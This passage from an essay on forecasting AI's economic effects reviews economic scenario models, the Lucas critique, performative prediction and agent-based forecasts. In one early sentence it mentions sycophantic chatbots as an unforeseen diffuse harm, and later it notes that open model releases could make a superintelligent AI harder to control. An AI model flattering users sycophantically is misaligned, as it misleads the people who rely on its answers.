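Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised parts of this. In the 2025 guide, they say they should have been clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse harm, such as the effects of sycophantic chatbots, which surprised most observers. They warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they separate their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. Slow diffusion does not protect people from hackers, because a hacker can use AI without first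 reorganising a company.

They accept that restricting access to a model may help for a while. But models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so they want governments to use those months to strengthen schools, hospitals and power grids. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and the slow pace of repairs there is consistent with that view.

The same essay explains that governments neglect resilience because it requires funding from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. This is a serious practical weakness, since a policy that would work in every future still has to be adopted before it protects anyone.

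### How the Anthropic scenarios work

A planner who wants robust policies needs a set of futures to test them against. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, describes three for the United States in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Unlike the occupational mobility model, the paper's model includes wages and derives the fall in demand for workers from assumptions about AI. But it has only two groups of occupations instead of 464. AI directly affects only the "cognitive" group, which includes management, professional, sales and office work and employs about 62 percent of workers.

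Each scenario starts with the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect (*m*), the share of that work for which people actually use it (*d*), and the productivity gain when they do (*a*, on a logarithmic scale). In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of work and people use it for 40 percent of that, so AI is involved in 12 percent of all work. The gain is 0.45, or about 57 percent. Workers receive 60 percent of national income, so productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by about:

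0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a* = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3 percent

Output rises by more than that, because firms also install more computers and other capital. The approximate change in output per worker is:

*mda* + (1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* − (1 − *σ*)*ψmda* − *σ*(*s*K/*s*L)Δln *r*

Here *ψ* is the share of AI's work that it does without a person (0.75), and *ρ* is the number of new human tasks for each task automated (0.25). The constant *σ* (0.5) measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Capital and labour start with shares *s*K and *s*L of income, 0.4 and 0.6, and Δln *r* is the rise in the cost of renting capital, about 0.045. With these numbers the formula gives:

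0.0540 + 0.0675 − 0.0203 − 0.0150 = 0.0862, or about 9 percent

The full model, which also allows for unemployment, gives 8.3 percent. The largest term, 0.0675, comes from capital taking over tasks and freeing people to produce something else.

The same term reduces the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, because payment for an automated task goes to the owners of capital. Human work becomes relatively more valuable as automated tasks get cheaper, which offsets 0.0203 of the fall, but the higher cost of capital adds 0.0150 to it. The total change is −0.0622, which lowers the labour share from 60 percent to about 56 percent. The average wage still rises, because output per worker grows by more than the labour share falls. The increase is 0.0862 − 0.0622 = 0.024, or about 2.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the full model.

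Unemployment arises because wages and workers both adjust slowly. When demand for cognitive workers falls, each year their pay falls only half of the remaining way to the level at which firms would employ them all, so firms lay some of them off. Those workers can look for jobs in the other group of occupations, but in normal times an hour of searching there is only 17% as effective as an hour of searching in their own group. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

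| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Total output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
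| Cognitive workers' wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly all the extra income from AI goes to owners of capital, so total labour income is almost the same as without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP could keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI, but they know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

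### What they measured and what they assumed

The first four rows of the table are assumptions about 2030. Korinek and colleagues took normal rates of hiring and job loss from official surveys. They based the starting values for AI on records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude and on the Census Bureau's survey of firms. Nobody can yet measure how hard it will be for workers displaced by AI to change occupation, because AI has displaced too few workers.

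Some assumptions that all three scenarios share matter as much as the differences between them. If investors supply extra capital reluctantly, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends 9.2 percent below its no-AI level, but if they supply any amount at an unchanged return, it ends 30.1 percent above. How fast wages adjust also matters. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than without AI if wages are fully flexible, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed, while very rigid wages leave them earning 2.8 percent more, with 24 percent unemployed.

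The scenarios also combine faster progress with greater disruption, which need not go together. Korinek and colleagues combined the substantial scenario's capability and adoption with the extreme scenario's automation and job-search difficulties, and assumed scarce capital. Output still rose by 7.2 percent, but total labour income fell by 4.3 percent of GDP. In all three standard scenarios, total labour income ends slightly above its no-AI level, so a minister who saw only those might wrongly conclude that AI cannot reduce workers' total income.

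The model also omits advances in robotics, government responses and business cycles. It leaves out the further job losses that would follow when laid-off workers cut their spending, so the extreme scenario could be worse in reality.

### Which early observations would tell the scenarios apart

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI able to affect 14 percent of work and people using it for 10 percent of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. Because they share this starting point, slow adoption so far cannot rule out the extreme scenario. The paper's growth curves imply that AI's share of all work would reach about 1.9, 2.8 or 4.5 percent by mid-2027, depending on the scenario, and 2.6, 5.3 or 11.6 percent by mid-2028. Output and unemployment differ between the scenarios mostly after 2027, so the amount of work people do with AI should give an earlier warning than employment data.

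The share of affected work that people do with AI will be difficult to measure. In mid-2027, the modest and substantial scenarios would differ by only about four percentage points (12 versus 16 percent). The starting figure of 10 percent is a judgement, because the Census Bureau counts firms that use AI, and those firms use it for only some of their work. Statistical offices would have to ask workers how often they use AI for each task. Korinek and colleagues also suggest tracking the productivity gain per task and how long displaced workers take to find a job.

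### Objections and replies

When estimates of extra output range from 1.6 to 32.4 percent, a minister who dislikes spending money can point to the modest scenario, say that nobody knows what will happen, and use that as an excuse to wait. Defenders of robust policy can reply that the minister should at least adopt the measures that cost little in the modest scenario and decide in advance what will trigger the rest. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a policy framework from Anthropic that covers three scenarios with different levels of unemployment and relies on better economic measurement.

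Triggers work well only if they are tied to the right measure. A scheme that started when total unemployment reached 6 percent would not start before 2030 in the substantial scenario, even though cognitive occupations would have lost 3.9 percent of their jobs since mid-2026.

Critics can also object that resilience measures have to be designed for particular problems. Unemployment insurance would help many people if wages were rigid, but very few in the version of the extreme scenario where cognitive workers keep their jobs and lose 42 percent of their pay. Those workers would need insurance against lower wages. Retraining likewise requires some idea of which occupations will be hiring. *AI Behavioral Science* makes the general point that people can deal better with displacement if they anticipate it properly.

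Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply for cyberattacks, since a hospital can repair known weaknesses without predicting who will exploit them. For jobs, a government could base support on lost income, whatever the cause, which would cover both lower pay and unemployment. For surprises such as sycophantic chatbots, they can point to the duty to report harmful incidents, which might have revealed the problem sooner, though not in advance. These measures reduce the need for specific forecasts but don't remove it, because governments can't strengthen everything at once.

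The hardest objection to answer is that choosing scenarios already involves judging how likely they are. Korinek and colleagues chose theirs to match the range of published predictions, and left out rapid progress in robotics. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside economists considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what can already be seen in the data. Readers may also mistake the middle scenario for a forecast, especially since the median answers in the paper's survey of 10,980 American adults lead to similar results. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities, but they describe slow change as the "median outcome", which is a rough statement of probability.

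Defenders can answer that a rough judgement is often enough. If little job loss and heavy job loss were the only possible futures in the ministry's example, the ministry would have to be at least 97 percent sure of little job loss for doing nothing to have a lower expected cost than the standby scheme. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence. But the result can still depend on which futures the ministry considers. Suppose it adds one in which nearly all clerks lose their jobs and retraining everyone in advance would save $90 billion compared with the standby scheme. Retraining then has the lowest maximum regret, so the ministry has to decide whether that future is plausible enough to include.

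Some decisions may have no robust option. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition among developers and the open release of models, which they think will strengthen society if AI is a normal technology. They concede that the same policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but no government can undo an open release. A government deciding whether to allow such releases therefore has to judge how likely superintelligence is.

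## Whether societies can be predicted at all

Such a judgement assumes that people can make useful predictions about a society years ahead. Some philosophers and social scientists doubt this, and would doubt it even if modellers had perfect data and unlimited computing power. They point to future discoveries, people's ability to adapt, forecasts that change the outcomes they predict, and chance. Each of these arguments rules out only some forecasts about AI.

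### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Karl Popper, who favoured reform in small steps, also gave the best-known argument against predicting history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper as calling the second premise "convincing in itself". His reason was that people who could work out today what they will only discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. For example, an engineer who could have explained in 1990 exactly how ChatGPT would work would already have invented it.

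This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes predict how fast a field will improve without knowing how. AI researchers have found that a model's "loss", a measure of its errors in training, varies regularly with its size, data and computing power. Lee considers AI progress partly predictable for this reason. But an employer can't tell from a low loss whether the model can settle a customer's complaint, and Lee warns that the link between test results and performance at work can change quickly.

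Popper's argument is weaker when the technology already exists. Dots are on sale, so forecasting how many offices will use them in a year doesn't require predicting their invention. The number depends on prices, budgets and how quickly employers copy one another. But knowledge still grows as a technology spreads, and employers may have as much to learn about AI agents as factory owners once had about electric motors. It is much easier to forecast how many firms will buy an agent than how they will organise their offices once they understand it.

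Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Mises Wire mentions a similar defence of Karl Marx, whom Popper criticised, that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Modellers can say the same of their conditional projections.

### People who adapt to new conditions

Conditional projections are still open to the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) criticized economists for estimating from past data how consumers and companies respond to changes in income, prices or taxes, and then using those estimates to compare new policies. A new policy can change what people expect, and therefore how they respond.

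One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 percent of its value in a year, and interest is 14 percent. Owning the machine for a year then costs $29. A permanent credit of 10 percent cuts the price to $90 every year, which reduces that cost by a tenth, or $2.90.

If everyone instead knows that the credit will end after a year, a company still pays $90, but its used machine will be worth $85 next year because new ones will cost $100 again. The company loses $5 in value and $12.60 in interest, a total of $17.60, so the credit saves it $11.40. That gives it almost four times as much reason to buy now as a permanent credit would. Lucas put the ratio at about 4.5 for a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after five, though he expected it to be somewhat lower if companies adjust slowly. An economist who had studied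 only permanent credits would badly underestimate the effect of a temporary one.

Expectations could change clerks' behaviour too. A clerk who expects an AI agent to take over the work may retrain early, and a school leaver may never become a clerk. The occupational mobility model uses a fixed pattern of job changes, so it would not capture either effect.

Lucas praised economists' short-term forecasts, which they kept accurate by adjusting their equations whenever recent predictions had been too high or too low. But he argued that this success is no evidence that the same equations can be used to predict what an untried policy would do. The Lucas critique therefore undermines conditional projections more than unconditional forecasts, even though conditional projections look more modest.

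Farmer replies that simulated people can adapt. That reply would work for the tax credit if each simulated firm compared today's price with the price it expects next year. Firms would hurry to buy before the credit ended, even if past data contained no such rush, and the relation between tax credits and investment would change in the simulation much as it would in reality.

The modeller still has to decide how firms form their expectations. Lucas thought economists could assess a policy that followed a stable rule everyone understood. He was much less hopeful about new policies. He wrote that because an American tax credit introduced in 1962 was new, it was difficult, perhaps impossible, to infer what companies had expected. Employers' expectations of AI agents are at least as hard to infer, so a modeller who writes rules for employers has to guess what they expect.

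Some modellers hope to avoid writing rules for how actors behave by having a large language model play them, a method called generative simulation. Lee describes a simulation in which 8.4 million New Yorkers decide whether to take part in the labour market. Modellers can place such actors in an unprecedented future and see what they do. But a language model has learned from what people wrote in the past, and Lee cautions that its behaviour may reflect its own biases and the wording of its instructions. A generative simulation can suggest reactions that a modeller had not considered, but it is weak evidence that real people would react that way.

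### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also form expectations from published forecasts. Suppose gloomy forecasts lead employers to postpone hiring, so that the unemployment rate equals 4 percent plus 0.2 times the published forecast. If a labour ministry publishes a forecast of 4 percent, unemployment will be 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 percent, and the forecast will be wrong. If it publishes 5 percent, unemployment will be 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 percent, and the forecast will be right. If it publishes nothing, unemployment will be 4 percent, so a forecast of 4 percent is correct only if it is kept private.

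In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their argument. If *P* is the public forecast and *R*(*P*) is the outcome once people have reacted, the forecaster needs a *P* for which

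*R*(*P*) = *P*

Such a forecast exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, and stays within fixed limits. Unemployment, for example, must lie between 0 and 100 percent. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, the outcome can't be higher. Because *R* never jumps, the forecast and the outcome must be equal at some point from 0 to 100.

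The guarantee fails if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. Suppose unemployment will be 7 percent without a government jobs programme and 5 percent with one, and the government will start the programme if the forecast is at least 6 percent, but not otherwise. Any forecast below 6 percent leads to 7 percent unemployment, and any forecast of 6 percent or more leads to 5 percent, so no forecast can be right. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

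Even where a correct forecast exists, Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. A ministry that doesn't know this could try publishing each outcome as its next forecast. In the first example, it would publish 4 and see 4.8, publish 4.8 and see 4.96, then publish 4.96 and see 4.992, getting closer to the correct forecast of 5 each time.

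*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process for machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank can then retrain its model on the results, repeatedly. The paper proves that retraining settles on a stable model under certain mathematical conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on people's behaviour. Without these conditions, it may never settle. Suppose a government reacts so strongly to forecasts of high unemployment that unemployment equals 11 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 5 would still come true, but a ministry that began with 4 and used each result as its next forecast would see 6.2, then 3.56, then about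 6.7, moving further from 5 each time.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always learn to make predictions that match outcomes on average, even when reactions to a forecast change abruptly, if they can choose their predictions partly at random. In the jobs programme example, the ministry could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 5.9 or 6.1 percent. Unemployment would then be 7 or 5 percent respectively, so forecasts and outcomes would both average 6 percent, but every forecast would be wrong by more than a percentage point.

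Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes much more closely than this and still be useless. Suppose depositors react to warnings so that a bank's chance of failing always equals the published probability. If a forecaster publishes 50 percent for every bank, about half will fail, as predicted, but the forecast won't help anyone tell which ones. If the forecaster publishes 0 percent instead, none will fail. Accuracy therefore can't be the only standard for a forecast that affects people, because the forecaster partly chooses what happens to them.

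A forecast can fulfil or defeat itself, depending on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits. A warning about clerical jobs could prompt both responses. If students avoid secretarial courses, fewer clerks will be looking for work later, and the warning will partly defeat itself. The forecaster would then score worse even though the warning had served its purpose. If employers stop hiring because they expect other employers to stop, the warning helps to fulfil itself.

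Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, fears that talk of an AI jobs apocalypse is helping to bring one about. He wrote in the New York Times on 22 June 2026 that when millions of people act on negative expectations, "fear can actually help birth the reality", according to Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*. Roytburg (2026), in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling*, summarises his historical evidence. Only about 2 percent of American households owned shares in 1929, so Shiller argues that the crash could not have caused the Great Depression by itself. In his account, the Depression became much worse because people who were suddenly unsure of their future income stopped spending. He also cites a study that found spending rose in cities where more people could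 hear a 1935 radio talk by President Roosevelt.

The study of Roosevelt's talk is some evidence that words can affect spending, but Shiller doesn't show how much fear of AI affects hiring now. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Roytburg also reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI. That finding does not refute Shiller, because employers could cut hiring in all occupations and leave the mix unchanged. The size of the effect matters a great deal, because if the 0.2 in the ministry's example were 0.02, a forecast of 4 percent would produce unemployment of 4.08 percent, and the ministry could ignore the problem.

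Forecasters can't avoid these effects by calling their work a scenario. Citrini Research used that label for a post about how AI might destroy the business of many established companies, and Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* names the post as one catalyst of a fall in share prices.

### The Music Lab experiment

Imitation can make outcomes unpredictable even when nobody publishes a forecast. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this on a website called Music Lab. Across two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

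Each experiment randomly assigned a fifth of its participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero, so the eight worlds were in effect eight runs of the same history, whereas outside an experiment people can observe only one.

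Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. They measured unpredictability by the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds. Shares varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Unpredictability was even greater in the second experiment, which made imitation easier by listing songs in order of popularity.

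More research on the songs or listeners could not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners. But in both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. People also downloaded about the same number of songs with and without imitation (1.2 and 1.1 per person in the first experiment, and 1.4 and 1.5 in the second). A record company could have forecast roughly how many songs people would download, and that imitation would widen the gap between hits and failures, without knowing which songs would become hits.

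Salganik and colleagues think imitation is much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews. An early lead may therefore heavily influence which company's AI agent becomes the standard in offices and which false story spreads online.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik later helped to test how well researchers can predict individual lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of families in large American cities who had a child around 2000. The teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had been laid off. The organisers tested the predictions out of sample, on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

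*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes the task for grades. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's life up to age nine, and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The best prediction scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for every child and 1 is perfect. The score compares squared errors, so the typical error was only about 10 percent smaller than the error from guessing the average. Predictions of the other five outcomes were also poor.

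To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended this, and his grades recovered. These events happened too late for any survey at age nine to record them.

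Lundberg and colleagues separate two sources of error. One is the variation in outcomes among children whose recorded information is identical, which no method can remove without new information. The other is the method's failure to learn the true average outcome for such children. Recording more about each child reduces the first error but can increase the second, because a few thousand families are too few to learn how thousands of details relate to the outcome. Better AI and larger samples might therefore improve on 0.19, but nobody could have used them to learn about Charles's basement in advance.

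### Why totals can be easier

Totals can be predicted well even when individual lives are predicted poorly. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the rate of layoffs in the Challenge's training data as 21 percent. Suppose 10,000 parents each have a 21 percent chance of being laid off, and one layoff doesn't affect another. A ministry couldn't say who would lose their job, but its estimate of 2,100 layoffs would be within about 80 of the true number 95 percent of the time, because the unexpected events in individual lives would largely cancel out.

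They cancel out only if they are independent. If many employers adopt the same AI agent in the same year and every parent's chance of a layoff rises to 30 percent, about 3,000 of the 10,000 parents will be laid off. The ministry's error of 9 percentage points will be just as large with a million parents.

Imitation can also make totals less predictable. In Music Lab, it mostly affected which songs people chose. But when employers copy one another in deciding whether to replace clerks, a few early decisions could change the total number of jobs, or at least how soon jobs disappear.

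Experts' record suggests that totals for a whole society are hard to forecast in practice. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast such totals. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simpler models and relied on earlier data. The results don't rule out better forecasts.

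### Which forecasts remain possible

The table applies these arguments to clerical work. The horizons are rough judgements.

| Question | Horizon | Main obstacle | What a forecaster could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a particular clerk lose her job? | One year | Events in her life and workplace that nobody has recorded | A probability, usually close to the average for similar clerks |
| How many office jobs will there be? | One or two years | A shock that affects many employers at once | A number with a range |
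| How many firms will use today's AI agents? | One or two years | Employers who copy one another | A range, which the forecaster revises often |
| Which company's agent will lead the market? | Several years | Imitation and early luck | A forecast that a few products will dominate |
| What would a new retraining grant do? | Several years | Clerks and employers who adapt to the grant | A conditional projection, more reliable if the grant resembles earlier ones |
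| What will office workers do all day? | Ten years or more | Inventions and ways of working that nobody has discovered | Scenarios |

A forecast of total office employment over ten years falls between these cases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection will probably be roughly right if office employment keeps changing slowly. But forecasting whether AI will turn the slow decline into a fast one requires foreseeing what AI will be able to do, and Popper's argument applies to that kind of prediction.

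Faster AI progress shortens all these horizons. When office software changed little from year to year, a two-year forecast of clerical work was almost entirely about how existing products would spread. If developers release several stronger models within two years, such a forecast depends on systems that don't exist yet.

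## How well simulation models have forecast

Modellers have tested agent-based models against real figures by forecasting totals a year or two ahead, where useful forecasts should be possible if they are possible anywhere. Few tried this until recently, because most wanted to reproduce general patterns, such as booms and crashes, in an economy that resembled no particular country. Since 2020, several teams have instead loaded their models with one country's records from one date and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

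### The British lockdown forecast

Farmer's group at Oxford produced the best-known success. On 22 May 2020, two months after Britain's lockdown began, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020) forecast that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1 percent. Nine months after the forecast, *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) compared it with others made in May 2020.

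| Forecast made in May 2020 | Fall in output | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | 21.5% | 0.6 |
| Median of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 |
| Bank of England | 30% | 7.9 |

The model is an input-output model that tracks what 55 industries buy from one another. It has one representative firm for each industry and one household for all consumers, so it lacks the many different actors found in most agent-based models. But its firms do follow rules of thumb and interact, and the economy need not be in equilibrium.

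Each step of the simulation is one day. Firms first hire or dismiss workers, depending on whether they had too few or too many the day before. The household then decides what to buy, and firms order supplies from one another. Next, firms produce as much as they can, and if that is less than customers ordered, every customer gets the same proportion of their order. Finally, firms update their stocks and pay wages. The amount a firm produces is:

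output = min(what its workers can make, what its inputs allow, what customers ordered)

Suppose a furniture maker normally makes 100 tables a day. In lockdown its remaining workers could make 70, it has enough wood for 60, and customers order 80. It makes 60, and each customer gets three quarters of their order. The firm now has more workers than it can use, so each day it dismisses a fifteenth of the remaining surplus. Those workers spend less, which reduces orders in other industries.

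The most original part of the model is how it decides which missing inputs can stop production. Pichler and colleagues had the research firm IHS Markit ask 30 industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months. The analysts scored an input 1 if it was critical, 0 if not, and 0.5 if in between. In the May forecast, only a shortage of critical inputs could stop production. This approach was meant to avoid two errors in other models. Many input-output models assume that an industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, so closing restaurants would halt steel production because steelmakers buy restaurant meals. Other models let firms replace one input with another too easily, so steelmakers could make up for missing iron with more energy.

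The modellers also had to estimate how many people the lockdown would keep from working. For each industry they calculated:

share unable to work = (1 − share who can work from home) × (1 − share in essential work)

If 40 percent of an industry's workers can work from home and half the industry is essential, multiplying the share who cannot work from home (0.6) by the nonessential share (0.5) gives 30 percent. The estimates for consumer demand were adapted from ones the US Congressional Budget Office made in 2006 for a hypothetical pandemic.

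### Skill and luck in the British forecast

In their review of the forecast, Pichler and colleagues asked how much of its accuracy was due to luck. They reran the model with six versions of the lockdown's effect on workers and five assumptions about inputs, which gave 30 combinations. In 28 of these, the forecast of total output was within about 10 percentage points of the actual figure. In the other two, which combined severe lockdowns with the assumption that every input is essential, output fell by about 50 percent. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the choice of assumptions, and in May 2020 the modellers had little evidence for choosing among them.

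The modellers chose their assumptions well, partly by accident. They took their list of essential industries from the Italian government, although Britain's rules closed far fewer industries. When they later followed the British rules literally, most versions of the model underestimated the fall in output by 8 to 12 points. The Italian list worked better because many British firms, including car makers, closed without being ordered to. The modellers also reran their original combination of assumptions with better data on firms' stocks and some small improvements. The forecasts for individual industries improved, but the error in total output rose from 0.6 to 2.5 points. That is still better than the rival forecasts, but it suggests that the original forecast of total output was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out.

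The errors for individual industries were much larger, averaging about 14 points in the original forecast and 12 in the version the modellers preferred in hindsight. The model put vehicle production at 63 percent of its usual level, but the actual figure was slightly above 20 percent. It put air transport at about 50 percent, but the actual figure was 3 percent. The modellers suspect the model missed the car factories' closure because it left out shortages of imported parts and voluntary shutdowns. In the model, airlines stayed busy because companies still open kept buying business travel.

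Other results are better evidence that modeling the links between industries helped. Public administration and a group of miscellaneous scientific services both lost very few workers to the lockdown. Public administration hardly shrank, but the scientific services fell to about 75 percent of their usual output because their business customers cut back. The model reproduced this difference, which nobody could have inferred from the industries' own losses of workers.

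A ministry could have relied on this forecast to estimate how much tax revenue it would lose. But if it had used the forecast to find where workers would need help, it would have badly underestimated the trouble in car factories. The questions people ask about AI and clerks are closer to the one about where workers will need help.

The forecasters also knew a great deal about the shock. By 22 May, more than half the quarter had passed, and they knew when the lockdown had started and roughly which workplaces had closed. Nobody knows as much about what AI agents will do in offices over the next two years. The success is evidence that a model of this kind can predict how a shock spreads over a few months if the shock itself is already known.

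Pichler and colleagues wrote the 2020 paper mainly to forecast what would happen under different ways of reopening the economy. They projected that opening everything except consumer-facing industries would leave output 8 percentage points higher after a month than continuing the lockdown would. Britain could reopen in only one way, so nobody can check that comparison directly. The accurate forecast makes the comparison more credible but doesn't confirm it.

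### Forecasting Austria in ordinary years

One accurate forecast can't show that a method is reliable. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer test, on Austria. The model simulates each of the country's 8.9 million people, as well as firms in 62 industries, a government and a bank. Most of its settings come from census records, company registers and national accounts, which addresses the complaint that modellers can adjust such a model until it fits anything.

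The modellers set the model to match Austria in a given quarter and ran it forward for up to three years. They averaged 500 runs from that quarter, then repeated the process from the next, for a total of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019. In each simulated quarter, firms and households form expectations about growth and inflation, firms decide how much to produce, and buyers search for sellers.

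The simplest competing model was an AR(1), which forecasts next quarter's growth from this quarter's alone. For example, if growth averages 0.4 percent a quarter and half of any departure from that average carries over to the next quarter, current growth of 1.0 percent gives a forecast of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 percent for next quarter and 0.55 percent for the one after. A vector autoregression, or VAR, forecasts several series together from their past values, so exports can help forecast output. A vector error correction model, or VECM, also uses long-run relationships between the series and assumes that the series return to those relationships after drifting apart. The last competing model was a DSGE model, the standard equilibrium model that central banks use.

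Poledna and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss. Misses of 1 and 3 percent give √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.2 percent, compared with a plain average of 2 percent, because squaring gives large misses more weight. The table shows the errors for total output (GDP), in percent. The errors for the agent-based model, the DSGE model and the VECM are calculated from the percentage differences in the paper.

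| Quarters ahead | AR(1) | Agent-based model | DSGE | VAR | VECM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 4.06 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 2.97 | 2.78 | 5.83 | 2.06 |

The agent-based model forecast GDP about as well as the AR(1) rule, which is simple enough to run on a spreadsheet. It was very slightly better one quarter ahead and slightly worse after that, but these differences could easily be due to chance. So could the differences in nearly all its forecasts of inflation, household spending, investment and interest rates. The VECM, which contains no simulated people, had the lowest error for GDP at every horizon.

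How good the agent-based model looks depends heavily on the model it is compared with. Its error three years ahead was 49 percent lower than the VAR's but 3 percent higher than the AR(1) rule's. Even the 49 percent difference is not statistically significant, because the test covers less than ten years and so includes only three separate three-year periods. For the same reason, the test can't show that the models are equally good.

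Poledna and colleagues claim only that their agent-based model is the first that can compete with standard ones. That is an achievement, since critics had long said such models could not forecast at all. The model can also break its forecasts down by industry, which the AR(1) rule for GDP can't do. However, the comparisons with rival models are of national totals, and the British case shows that an accurate total can hide large errors in individual industries.

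A further test gave the models the true future values of exports, imports and government spending. In forecasts three years ahead, this reduced the AR(1) rule's error from 2.89 to 1.44 percent and the agent-based model's from 2.97 to about 1.26 percent. Adding these values therefore cut each model's error by more than half, while the agent-based model's error was only about an eighth lower than the AR(1) rule's when both had them. If this holds for AI, better estimates of how fast employers adopt it would improve forecasts much more than better simulations would.

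Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the modellers used revised statistics and Austria publishes its input-output tables four or five years late. They say they were mainly interested in how well the model fits Austrian data, and they leave for later a test using only the figures available at each date. An official who has to act on this year's first estimates should expect larger errors.

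### Tests in other countries

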